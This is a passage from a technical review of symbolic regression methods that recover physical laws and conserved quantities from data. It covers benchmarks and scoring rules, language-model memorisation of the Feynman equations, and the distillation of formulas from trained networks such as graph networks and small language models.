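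Even over a large region, a low loss does not prove that a law exists. In the range Adriazola and colleagues studied, the Hénon–Heiles system, a model of a particle moving in two dimensions, has a second global conserved quantity only when its parameter ε equals −1/3. The networks still reached a low loss at ε = −0.3 and ε = −0.2 in every region tested, probably because they had learned an approximate version of the law that holds at −1/3. The loss clearly rose with the size of the region only once ε reached −0.1.

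In the three-body problem, the number of conserved quantities found depends on which forms are allowed. With no restrictions, version 2.0 found 11, as the theorem predicts for 12 variables. When Liu and colleagues required each quantity to be a sum of terms for single bodies and terms that depend on the distance between two bodies, it found the four that physicists recognise: energy, angular momentum and two components of momentum. With masses in the ratio 400:20:1, it found five. Liu and colleagues suggest that the heaviest body's momentum is nearly constant, which accounts for two quantities, and that the middle body orbits it like a planet, which accounts for the other three.

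Chaotic systems can also produce expressions that are nearly constant without being laws. The program in *From Data to Laws* (Ray, 2026) accepts an expression only if it varies very little along each trajectory and differs enough between trajectories. In tests on nine systems, it found laws in the four that had them and reported none for the other five. But Ray chose the search method to suit each system. For example, the search included logarithms for the predator-prey model, whose conserved quantity contains them. The program may therefore do worse on an unknown system.

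### Sparse invariants

The search needs no neural network if a researcher can supply the equations and a library of likely terms. In *Discovering New Interpretable Conservation Laws as Sparse Invariants*, Liu, Sturm and colleagues (2023) write the conserved quantity as a weighted sum of library terms, H = θ₁b₁ + θ₂b₂ + …, much as SINDy does for a rate of change. The condition ∇H · **f** = 0 then gives a linear equation for the weights at each sampled state.

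For the spring with a library of x², xv and v², the three terms change at rates 2xv, v² − x² and −2xv. Two states are enough to find the weights:

at x = 1, v = 1: 2θ₁ − 2θ₃ = 0
at x = 1, v = 2: 4θ₁ + 3θ₂ − 4θ₃ = 0.

These give θ₂ = 0 and θ₁ = θ₃, so the conserved quantity is a multiple of x² + v².

Larger problems usually have several solutions, and standard linear algebra finds all of them at once. The program, called the Sparse Invariant Detector, then combines the solutions to make as many weights as possible zero or nearly zero, and uses the rank test to remove redundant ones. A model of three competing species had the equations dx/dt = x(y − z), dy/dt = y(z − x) and dz/dt = z(x − y). A library of powers and products up to the third degree gave four solutions, of which two were independent: x + y + z and xyz. With a library up to the second degree, the program found only x + y + z and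 could not detect that anything was missing.

For a small tetrahedron of ideal fluid, the method found 14 conserved quantities, two more than the 12 that specialists had worked out by hand. The two new ones are related to angular momentum about the tetrahedron's centre of mass, and people had wrongly assumed that they followed from the others.

In a model of atmospheric ozone formation with 11 chemicals, the program found that carbon and nitrogen are conserved. It also found a third, unexplained sum of concentrations that varied by less than 0.1% in 995 of 1,000 simulations, but by almost 1% in the worst case. The program's carbon and nitrogen sums never varied by more than about one part in 10¹¹. This difference suggests the third sum is only approximately conserved, though Liu, Sturm and colleagues left the question open.

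### Why no formula is unique

If H is constant along every trajectory, so are H², √H, e^H and any other function of H. If there are two conserved quantities, H₁ and H₂, then H₁ + H₂ and H₁ − H₂ are also conserved, and knowing this pair is equivalent to knowing the original two. The data therefore determine how many independent quantities there are and which states share the same values, but not the formulas for those quantities.

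This caused a practical problem for the first version of AI Poincaré, because AI Feynman needs a target value for each row of data. Liu and Tegmark chose two trajectories and asked for a formula equal to 1 on the first and 2 on the second. But many formulas can satisfy this. If the two trajectories of a spring are circles of radius 1 and 2, both of these do:

√(x² + v²) and (x² + v² + 2)/3.

Testing the two formulas on a third trajectory doesn't distinguish them, since both are constant there too. Liu and Tegmark counted a formula for the spring as correct only if it had the form cx² + dv² + e, with c and d within 3% of each other. By that rule, the second formula recovers the energy and the first does not, although the first is shorter and just as constant.

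Version 2.0 needs no target values, but the order of its search affects which formulas it returns. The oscillator with equal frequencies has four simple conserved quantities: the energies H₁ and H₂, the angular momentum L = xv_y − yv_x, and the less familiar K = xy + v_xv_y. Only three are independent, because L² + K² = 4H₁H₂. The program found H₁, H₂ and K, then rejected L as redundant. It found K before L because it tries plus signs before minus signs. If it had tried minus signs first, it would have returned L and rejected K.

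Some methods avoid formulas altogether. Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić (2022), in *Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning*, treat each trajectory as a cloud of points and measure how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match another. For two circular spring trajectories, this distance is the difference in radius. The method then maps the trajectories according to these distances, and each independent direction on the map corresponds to a conserved quantity. For the spring, the position on the map is cos(π√(E/E₀)), where E is the energy and E₀ is the highest energy in the data. This position orders the trajectories by energy but is not the energy itself.

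Researchers have to add information to select a familiar conserved quantity, such as energy. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to output a number that stayed constant along each trajectory but varied between trajectories. For a pendulum and a spring, the squared correlation between this number and the energy was below 0.001. When they also trained the network to match the energy at the start of each trajectory, up to scale and offset, the squared correlation rose to at least 0.996. They concluded that constancy alone does not select the energy. But every conserved quantity of these two systems is a function of the energy, so the near-zero correlation may mean that the first network had not found a conserved quantity. Each spring trajectory also covered only about half a cycle, and the researchers trained each network from a single random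 initialization.

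## How recovery is scored and when it succeeds

Liu and Tegmark counted a formula for the spring's energy as correct only if it had one particular form. Every recovery rate depends on a rule for what counts as correct. Some rules compare a formula's predictions with data, while others compare the formula itself with the true law, and the two kinds often give different results.

### Fit inside and outside the sampled range

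The simplest score is prediction error on held-out data. Many benchmarks accept a formula if its relative error stays within a tolerance, such as 1%, at every test point. Others require an R² above 0.999. A wrong formula can pass either test if the test data cover the same range as the training data.

For example, suppose y is the share of the temperature difference between a cup of coffee and the room that remains after time x. In suitable units, Newton's law of cooling gives y = e^(−x). Between 0 and 1, this fraction is almost the same:

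y = (12 − 6x + x²)/(12 + 6x + x²).

| x | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−x) | 0.6065 | 0.3679 | 0.1353 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
| Fraction | 0.6066 | 0.3684 | 0.1429 | 0.1045 | 0.3023 |

Up to x = 1, the two differ by at most 0.15%. But after about x = 3.5, the fraction predicts that the coffee will warm up again. An out-of-distribution test at x = 5 would expose the mistake, because the fraction is about 15 times too large there.

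Such a test works only if the new data come from a range where the formulas differ. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) give the example of x² and x² + log x in *ERBench*. The two differ greatly near zero but by only 0.05% at x = 100, where a little noise would hide the difference. They therefore prefer to compare the formulas directly.

### Comparing the formulas themselves

Kahlmeyer and colleagues use the same rule as Matsubara and colleagues, which allows a recovered formula to differ from the law by a constant term or factor. For example, 3/r² counts as a recovery of 1/r², but 1/(r² + 0.01) does not. Algebra software can check this by simplifying the difference and the ratio of the two formulas. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether two formulas are equivalent, so the software may reject a correct answer that it cannot simplify. Kahlmeyer and colleagues instead evaluate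 both formulas at 1,000 random points and check whether the difference or the ratio stays constant. In tests on pairs made from the Feynman equations, neither method made a mistake, and the numerical check took 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 2.55 seconds for the algebra software.

Other researchers use a language model as the judge. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether two formulas match once their constants are removed. Under this looser rule, e^(−2x) matches e^(−5x). GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human judges on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems. In *LLM-ACES* (2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to put both formulas in a standard form first, and its verdicts matched manual review in 98.4% of cases. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a common error in which the judge also changes the constants of the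 true formula. Such a judge could set the coefficient of a true term to zero and then accept a formula that lacks the term.

Tree similarity gives partial credit. Suppose the law is (x + y)·z and a program returns (x + y) + z. The two trees share the subexpressions x, y, z and x + y, and each has one more of its own. The Jaccard index is the number of shared subexpressions divided by the number of distinct subexpressions in both trees combined, here 4/6, or about 0.67. The tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other. Here it is 1, or 0.1 when divided by the ten nodes in the two trees. Both scores make the answer look nearly right, but at x = y = z = 10 the law gives 200 and the returned formula gives 30.

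For methods like SINDy, researchers often score recovery by counting terms. Recall is the share of the true terms that the method found, and precision is the share of the terms it returned that are true. Recall alone is of little use, because a method that returned every term in the library would have a recall of 1 whenever the library contained the true terms.

Mathevon, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery*, compare these scores on a partial differential equation (PDE), which involves rates of change in space as well as time. The true equation, which can produce chaotic patterns, is

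uₜ = −u·uₓ − uₓₓ − uₓₓₓₓ,

where the subscript t means a rate of change in time and each x means one in space. They made up two imperfect answers:

A: uₜ = −0.99u·uₓ − 0.98uₓₓ − 0.985uₓₓₓₓ

B: uₜ = −0.89u·uₓ − 0.9uₓₓ − 0.85uₓₓₓₓ + 0.0004u − 0.0008uₓ·uₓₓ.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 3/5 |
| Tree edit distance (0 is identical) | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Exact equivalence | no | no |
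| Language model's verdict | approximately equivalent | not equivalent |

Equation A fails the exact rule but has perfect recall and precision. Precision also doesn't depend on the size of a false term, so B would still score 3/5 if its two extra coefficients were a thousand times larger.

Mathevon and colleagues reviewed the evaluations of 36 equation-discovery methods and found that 27 measured prediction accuracy and 23 measured recovery. Only six tested how well the equations generalise to new conditions. In their own experiments with two programs and four equations, tests of extrapolation or physical consistency could completely reverse a ranking based on accuracy or recovery.

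### From SRBench to a secret test

SRBench, which William La Cava and colleagues released in 2021, compared 14 methods on 252 problems, as Gupta and LaGrow (2026) note in *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression*. It combined the Feynman equations, a small set of dynamical systems, and datasets with no known formula. The benchmark gave the field a common test, but developers could tune their programs to the formulas once they were public. Its organisers added hidden formulas for competitions in 2022 and 2023, and the latest version ranks programs mainly by prediction accuracy.

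ERBench focuses on recovery. Developers can practise on 10,000 public formulas, but it keeps the 1,000 test formulas secret and gives them only the data. The website shuffles the problems, rows and variables for each request and returns only overall scores, so it is hard to work out the answers through repeated attempts. Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran five programs with default settings, along with ordinary linear regression for comparison.

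| Program | Formulas recovered | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 0.49 |
| gplearn (genetic programming) | 5% | 0.27 |
| DSR | 0% | 0.28 |
| E2E | 0% | 0.17 |
| Operon | 0% | 0.13 |
| Linear regression | 0% | 0.25 |

Operon is among the best programs at fitting noisy data, but it recovered none of the true formulas here, and its formulas were less similar to them than a simple linear formula was. Kahlmeyer and colleagues attribute such low scores to searching only for a good fit, which produces long formulas with many wrong parts. Tuning might improve the results, and the comparison included no systems built on language models.

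Recovery also depends on the target's complexity. On the Feynman equations, PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13.

### Did language models memorise the answers?

A language model may have read the Feynman equations in its training data, along with explanations of their variables. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by having a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, propose formulas for 100 Feynman problems and for new problems they had written. On the Feynman problems, the error dropped sharply within the first few attempts, and the formulas were much closer to the correct answers than on the new problems. They interpret this as recall, since a search would improve more gradually.

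Their benchmark, LLM-SRBench, has 239 problems of two types. The 111 in LSR-Transform are Feynman equations solved for a different variable. For example, F = Gm₁m₂/r² might become r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The other 128, in LSR-Synth, combine standard terms with invented ones. In chemistry, a reaction rate might contain the usual −kA, where A is a concentration, plus an invented term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). Xia and colleagues used a version of LSR-Synth to test SR-Scientist.

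Across all the methods Shojaee and colleagues tried, scores were much lower on LSR-Transform than on Feynman equations with the same number of nodes. This supports the memorisation explanation but is not conclusive, because they had removed every transformed problem that a language model could solve without data. That filter would have widened the gap even if memorisation had not raised the Feynman scores.

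LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini had the best symbolic accuracy at publication, 31.5% on LSR-Transform. Shojaee and colleagues also give 28.1% as the best result on LSR-Synth, but in their detailed results this score covers only the 25 materials problems. The best scores in the other fields were 25.3% in biology, 11.1% in chemistry and 9.9% in physics. These figures are now out of date, since the models were small or old even in 2025.

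Programs without a language model can also exceed 31.5%. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) reports 37.8% for PySR on the same problems. The paper's own system, in which a language model uses physical reasoning to set up the search, reached 42.3% when it kept the best-fitting of three runs.

### Scores in 2026

By October 2026, programs could fit most of LSR-Synth. In *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote and revised a set of analysis tools, and a small open model learned to use them. The system fitted 79.1% of the problems to within 1% at every test point. If we ignore the worst 5% of points, as Xia and colleagues did when they scored SR-Scientist, the figure is 96.1%, compared with 63.6% for SR-Scientist.

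However, GPT-5.5 had developed the tools on these same problems. The 240 Feynman problems rebuilt by Matsubara and colleagues, half of which include irrelevant variables, are a fairer test because Li and colleagues didn't use them during development. Li and colleagues' system reached an R² above 0.999 on 63.8% of them, compared with 44.6% for uDSR and 28.3% for PySR.

The language model contributed little to the final score on LSR-Synth. Running every tool once in a fixed order, with no model, fitted 77.5% of the problems, while the untrained model without tools fitted none. The tools' score dropped to 61.2% without a rule that chose the final formula by weighing error against length.

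The out-of-distribution score, at 85.3%, was higher than the ordinary one. Li and colleagues suggest this is because fewer of the true values in the new range are close to zero, where a tiny absolute error becomes a large relative one. So the higher score need not mean that the formulas are more accurate outside the training range than inside it.

All these scores measure fit, and symbolic accuracy is far lower. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collects the best published results for several systems on the same problems. SR-Scientist found the right structure in 7.8% of the problems, LLM-SR in 5.4% and PySR in 4.7%. Each had fitted at least six times as many to within 1%, so most of the formulas that passed the fit test had the wrong structure.

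### Expressible but almost never found

A program can miss a law even when it can express that law. Gupta and LaGrow studied this with small networks built from Odrzywołek's operation eml(x, y) = eˣ − ln(y). Each network is a tree with seven operations. During training, every operation takes a weighted mixture of its possible inputs. At the end, the program keeps only the input with the largest weight, which turns the network into a formula.

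They define recoverability as a probability:

R(A, f) = P(training network A produces f).

The probability that the final formula matches the target in both structure and value is taken over random starting weights and the training procedure. It was estimated by training each network many times and counting how often the formula matched.

One design lets x enter at every operation but y only at the tips of the tree, while another lets both variables enter only at the tips. The first can express every formula the second can, but it did not always find them more often. Here are the results for two of the target formulas, written in ordinary notation.

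| Target | x allowed everywhere | Both variables only at tips |
|---|---|---|
| e^e/(e^y − ln x) | 100% | 17% |
| e − eˣ + ln y | 0% | 99.6% |

The first column is based on 64 runs per target and the second on 256. Where none of the 64 runs succeeded, the true success rate is probably below about 6%, though not necessarily zero. For trees of a different shape, with an operation in both main branches, none of 3,776 runs succeeded with any design.

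Many runs failed at the last step, when the program replaced the mixture of inputs to each operation with a single input. Of 5,376 runs, 77% fitted the data well before this step, but only 32% did afterward. Gupta and LaGrow also found that success was related to how strongly the training signal reached each variable, though they do not claim to have shown that this is the cause.

The two designs normally start from different kinds of random weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design. In a related test with another operation, the tips-only design succeeded in 84% of runs with its usual starting weights and in none of 64 runs with the other design's. A recovery rate therefore means little unless researchers also report how they chose the starting weights.

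Repeating a search can help if each run's chance of success is not too small. At 17% per run, ten independent runs have about an 84% chance of finding the formula at least once. Gupta and LaGrow also raised the recovery rate on three test cases from 34.4% to 50.1% by training more than one design and keeping the formula with the lowest held-out error. But their data had no noise, so a correct formula had an error about 100,000 times smaller than a wrong one. With noisy data, the right formula would be harder to pick out.

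### A theorem for ideal measurements

Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, proved that recovery is possible under ideal conditions. Their equations have the form

∂u/∂t = f(t, u),

where u is the state at each place and time, and f is the unknown law. They represent f with a network made of ratios of polynomials and functions that the user chooses, such as sines.

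The theorem assumes that the network can express at least one law consistent with the equation and the measurements. As the measurements become complete and free of noise, the method recovers such a law. If several laws qualify, it recovers one whose parameters have the smallest penalty, and the user can define this penalty to favour short formulas. The theorem guarantees that the recovered law is the true one only under a further identifiability condition, which ensures that only one law fits.

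Perfect data do not guarantee this condition. Suppose u has the same value everywhere and decays as e^(−t). Both of these laws fit exactly:

∂u/∂t = −u and ∂u/∂t = −e^(−t).

If u started at 2 instead of 1, the first law would give 2e^(−t), which falls to zero, and the second would give 1 + e^(−t), which levels off at 1. As with the point moving round a circle, only an experiment with a different starting value can tell them apart. Morina and colleagues cite a recent result that, in general, a system's equations can be recovered from data only if the system is chaotic. That seems plausible, because a chaotic system visits many different states.

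The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so it does not give the chance of success for real data with a particular amount of noise or number of sensors. It also assumes that the network can express the law, which a researcher studying an unknown system cannot be sure of. Finally, it concerns the best solution to the fitting problem, which training may not reach, as Gupta and LaGrow's networks show. Morina and colleagues' numerical tests agreed with the theorem, but they describe the tests as first evidence that the method is practical.

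### What a success rate measures

Yao and colleagues showed how much a success rate can depend on the library. They built a simple program that used no information about what the variables meant. Its library contained powers, exponentials, logarithms, sines, cosines, square roots and some products, with at most 60 candidate terms per problem. The program added one term at a time and refitted all the constants, including those inside the terms. They then changed the source of the terms but kept the data, fitting method and targets the same.

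| Source of candidate terms | Within 1% | Right structure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Language model | 49.8% | 8.1% |
| Fixed library and language model | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Polynomials only | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| Polynomials and language model | 58.1% | 10.1% |

Limiting the library to polynomials cut the success rate by about two-thirds. The language model helped a lot only when the library lacked important functions. LSR-Synth's equations are new, but many of their parts are standard, so a high score on it does not show that a system used scientific knowledge. The test does not show what a language-model agent could do, because the model only proposed terms and could not revise its proposals based on the results.

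The structure column is also generous in one respect. The judge could set the coefficients of extra terms to zero, so a formula could pass even if the program had failed to remove those terms. But a formula passed only if the judge accepted it in all ten verdicts.

Changing the data can have just as large an effect. Kahlmeyer and colleagues gave three pre-trained transformers points from the curve y = x², and the models' success rates fell sharply when the points came from outside the range used in pre-training.

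A success rate therefore measures how well the data, library, search and target suit one another. PySR's 29% success rate on ERBench applies to its default settings and that collection of formulas. Its chance of finding a particular law in a new dataset could be close to 0% or 100%. Researchers can get a more relevant estimate by simulating data from several plausible laws, with the same range, noise and number of points as their own data, and counting how often the same search recovers each law.

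## Extracting formulas from trained networks

The success rates in the previous section come from searches on measured or simulated data. Researchers can run the same searches on data that a trained network produces, a method known as symbolic distillation. It has three steps and an optional fourth:

1. Choose a component, which may be a single layer or the whole network, and record its inputs and outputs on many examples.
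2. Run symbolic regression on these records, with a separate search for each output.
3. Choose a formula from the Pareto front.
4. If desired, put the formula in the component's place and see how well the altered network works.

An extracted formula may get its form from the training data, from structure that the designers built into the network, or from the particular weights that training produced. To tell which, researchers need a control, such as repeating the procedure with different data, a different network design, or no network.

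### Messages and forces

In the best-known example, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues simulated four or eight particles that attract or repel each other, and trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration. Each graph network contains two small networks. The first, the edge model, takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages arriving at each particle. The second, the node model, then uses this sum and the particle's own properties to predict its acceleration.

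Messages therefore play the same role in the network as forces do in Newtonian mechanics. But the network is trained only to predict accelerations accurately, so the messages need not equal the forces.

Cranmer and colleagues argued that they must nearly do so if they are small enough. Suppose the network is perfect for any number of particles, and ignore mass for now. If one neighbour sends the message **e**₁, the node model N has to turn it into the force **f**₁. If another neighbour alone sends **e**₂, N has to return **f**₂. When both are there, N receives the sum of the messages and has to return the sum of the forces, so

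N(**e**₁ + **e**₂) = N(**e**₁) + N(**e**₂).

A continuous function with this property is linear, so N multiplies the message by a fixed matrix. If messages have as many components as the force and the matrix has an inverse, each message is the force multiplied by that inverse, which makes it a rotated, stretched or skewed copy of the force.

If messages have 100 components and forces have two, the matrix has no inverse. Many different messages then produce the same force, and a message can contain anything that the node model ignores. Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions of the network:

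- The standard version had 100 components per message.
- The bottleneck version had two or three, to match the dimensions of the simulation.
- The L1 version had 100, but its training loss included the absolute size of the messages, which pushes unneeded components towards zero.
- The KL version treated each component as a random draw and penalised it for departing from a standard bell curve.

The analysis of the standard, L1 and KL versions covered the most active components. The middle columns of this table are for an inverse-square force in two dimensions, and the last column covers four force laws in two and three dimensions.

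| Version | Prediction error | R² of messages against forces | Laws recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 1.6 | 0.993 | 8 |
| L1 | 1.2 | 0.990 | 6 |
| KL | 9.3 | 0.770 | 4 |

The standard and bottleneck versions predicted equally well, but only the bottleneck version's messages matched the forces, so good predictions were not enough to make the law recoverable. The force may still have been present in the standard network, spread over all 100 message components. The R² here measures how well the forces explain the most active components and doesn't test whether a probe could read the forces from the whole message.

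### The formulas

For springs in two dimensions, the search on one message component of the L1 network returned

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the differences in position and r is the distance. This is very close to (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). A spring with a natural length of 1 pulls with a force proportional to (Δx, Δy)(1 − 1/r), so the message is a weighted sum of the force's two components, as the argument predicts. The small constant is harmless. A network that always sees four particles can add any constant to each message and have the node model subtract three times as much.

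For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, the bottleneck network gave

(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)·m₂/r³.

The distance dependence is right, because Δx/r³ is the horizontal component of an inverse-square force. But the true force is proportional to m₁m₂, and the formula omits m₁, the mass of the receiving particle. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, explain that the edge model can output the acceleration caused by a neighbour rather than the force, so the node model does not need to divide by m₁. Someone who read this message as a force would wrongly conclude that gravity does not depend on the mass of the body it pulls.

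Cranmer and colleagues also trained a network to output an energy as the sum of one term per particle and one per pair, and calculated the motion from that energy. For electric charges, the formula for the pair term was 0.0019q₁q₂/r, which is the correct form, plus terms that do not affect the motion.

The edge model had no force law built in. With the same design, the search returned a spring law for springs and an inverse-square law for gravity, so the law came from the data and the trained weights encoded it. The designers did assume that the separate effects of each neighbour add up, and they gave the search precomputed values of Δx, Δy and r. When Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa on the raw data for six particles, without a network, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted badly. This control shows that splitting up the problem helped. If finding each of two functions takes a billion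 tries, finding both at once could take a billion billion. But the control doesn't show that a trained network has to do the splitting. A fairer comparison would give Eureqa simulations of only two particles, or make it search for a sum over pairs.

Tan and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional experiments with SymTorch, a software library that automates the four steps using PySR. The bottleneck version again gave the right form every time, as did a new version that removed the least active message components during training. The KL version had yielded the 1/r law but not the 1/r² law in 2020, and in 2026 it yielded the 1/r² law but not the 1/r law. The standard version, which had yielded nothing in 2020, now gave the right form in four of eight message components, although Tan and colleagues accepted formulas with only Δx or Δy in them. A single success or failure with the KL or standard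 version is therefore weak evidence about its design.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict δ, the excess density of matter at a halo, from the halos nearby. They trained an L1 network on a simulated universe with 215,854 halos. Only one of its 100 message components varied noticeably, so they needed just two formulas, one for that component and one for the node model. Together these gave

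δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇).

M is a halo's mass, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the Cs are constants. After Cranmer and colleagues refitted the constants to the simulation, the formula's average error was 0.0882. A hand-designed formula based on the total mass within 20 distance units had an error of 0.121.

The new formula is more like the old one than it looks. The fitted value of C₇ is 20.3, so doubling the distance makes (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇ more than a million times larger. As a result, a neighbour counts almost fully inside a certain radius and hardly at all outside it. Some of the improvement may come from fitting that radius instead of fixing it at 20, as the old formula does. Testing the old formula with an adjustable radius would show whether this is the case.

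In a second test, they held out the densest fifth of the halos, trained a new network on the rest and distilled it into a formula. The formula had the same form as before, and they fitted its constants without the held-out halos.

| | Error on training halos | Error on hidden halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

An astronomer would prefer the formula because it is much more accurate on the hidden halos. But the same results are evidence against it as a description of the network, since two identical functions would make the same errors. The network was more accurate on the training halos, so it had learned something the formula leaves out, and it made mistakes on the hidden halos that the formula does not reproduce. Refitting the constants to the halos probably widened this gap, because it moved the formula towards the data rather than towards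 the network. Neither row measures behavioural faithfulness, because both compare outputs with the simulation rather than with each other.

### The solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied a similar method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals, without telling it the masses. They built in a good deal of physics:

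- **Newton's second law.** The network adds up the forces on each body and divides by a trainable number, which acts as the body's mass.
- **Newton's third law.** It computes one force for each pair of bodies and gives the second body the opposite force.
- **No special place.** Its inputs are the displacements between bodies, not their positions.
- **No special direction.** Training rotates the whole system at random at every step.
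- **Logarithmic distances and forces.** On these scales, any power law is a straight line, which is easy for a network to learn.

Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on 500 of the network's forces. They allowed only the four arithmetic operations, and supplied the learned masses, the displacement **r** and its length r. Of more than 100 million formulas, the one with the highest score was Newton's law:

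**F** = −GM₁M₂**r**/r³.

Both masses appear this time because the network always divides by M₁, so the force has to contain it.

The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge model with the formula and retrained the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies with little influence on others, such as Venus, which has no moon. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so the mass can be inferred only from the body's pull on others. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network, whose predicted planets drifted off course after several months. Again, the search had removed some of the network's errors, which is good for astronomy but means that the formula doesn't describe the network exactly.

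Nothing in the design favoured an inverse square over another power, so the exponent came from the data. The data came from NASA's Horizons system, which calculates positions from equations of motion that already include Newtonian gravity, with the starting conditions fitted to observations. The result is therefore closer to recovering a law from a simulation than from a telescope. Training the same network on an imaginary solar system with a different power law would confirm that the exponent it finds depends on the data.

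Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could recover Newton's law only because of the physical assumptions they had built in. Vafa and colleagues' transformer had none of these assumptions, and PySR did not find the law in its outputs. Removing the assumptions from Lemos and colleagues' model one at a time would show which ones matter.

### Physics in the training loss

Designers can also put physics into the training loss. A physics-informed neural network pays a penalty whenever its outputs violate a given equation. Tan and colleagues trained one to predict the temperature u at position x and time t along a rod that obeys the heat equation,

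∂u/∂t = α·∂²u/∂x².

They gave it ten measurements, and the penalties told it the equation, that the ends of the rod stay at zero and that the starting temperature is sin(πx). It had to learn α, the rate at which heat spreads, whose true value was 0.2. The correct solution is e^(−π²αt)·sin(πx). SymTorch distilled the network into

e^(−1.981t)·sin(3.144x),

which implies α ≈ 0.201. They also trained a standard network with the same design on the same ten points, but without the penalties. Its mean squared error was about 1,000 times larger, and they could not distil the solution from it.

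That comparison is a useful control, and it suggests that the formula came from the built-in physics. For any given α, the three penalties allow exactly one solution, so the ten measurements were needed only to determine α. If α were fixed at 0.2, a well-trained network should yield the same formula with no measurements. In another test, on a damped oscillator, SymTorch returned the damping coefficient as exactly 2.000, but the training loss already contained that value. The loss also contained the frequency, which SymTorch returned as 19.6 instead of 19.9.

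### Formulas inside a language model

SymTorch can treat a whole language model as one component. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and fitted a formula to its answers. PySR's preferred formula was

x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀)).

The correct product, x₀x₁, was also on the Pareto front. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. But the sine of a three-digit whole number, in radians, changes almost at random from one number to the next, so the term may only fit a few individual mistakes. Sine was one of the few functions the search could use. Testing the formula on new pairs of numbers, and repeating the search without sine, would show whether the error has this form.

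Tan and colleagues also replaced parts of a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each of its 28 layers contains a block called an MLP, which takes in 1,536 numbers and returns as many. Because that is far too many for symbolic regression, they compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They then fitted a formula to each of the 8 compressed outputs.

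They measured the damage by perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. The original model scored 10.79, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 11 equally likely options. The table shows how much perplexity rose when they replaced MLPs with formulas, starting with the layers where this did least harm. In the "compressed" column, the original MLPs stayed but operated on the compressed numbers. In the "bypassed" column, the MLPs passed their inputs on unchanged.

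| MLPs altered | Formulas | Compressed | Bypassed | Speed gain with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 12.6% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% |

For up to three MLPs, the formulas do about as well as the compressed originals. Tan and colleagues conclude that compression causes most of the damage, and that the formulas capture what the MLPs do. The bypassed column makes the second conclusion look weaker. Bypassing one MLP worsens the score by 0.57 and replacing it with formulas worsens it by 0.44, so the formulas preserve only about a fifth of the MLP's measured benefit. The formulas also failed badly in the model's second layer, where they raised perplexity by nearly 2,000, compared with about 5 for compression alone.

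Even successful formulas of this kind explain little. Their inputs are mixtures of 1,536 activations with no known meaning, so people cannot interpret the formulas the way they can interpret m₂/r³.

### Networks as noise filters

A network may help a search simply by smoothing the data. *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta, 2026) tested this with neural differential equations, in which a network outputs the rate of change of a system's state and a numerical solver follows those rates through time.

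Their test system was a simulation of bacteria adjusting to a change in food:

dψ/dt = 2.079 − 3.78φ − λ − λψ
dφ/dt = λ(χ − φ)
dχ/dt = 6·(ψ/(ψ + 0.161) − χ).

Here ψ is the amount of free amino acids relative to protein, φ is the share of protein in ribosomes (which make new protein), χ is the share of new protein that goes to ribosomes, and λ is the growth rate. Ioannou and colleagues ran PySR directly on the simulated data, and then on trajectories from a network they had trained on about a tenth as much data.

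| Equation | Direct, no noise | Direct, 5% noise | Via network, no noise | Via network, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dψ/dt | found | missed | missed | missed |
| dφ/dt | found | found | found | found |
| dχ/dt | found | missed | found | found |

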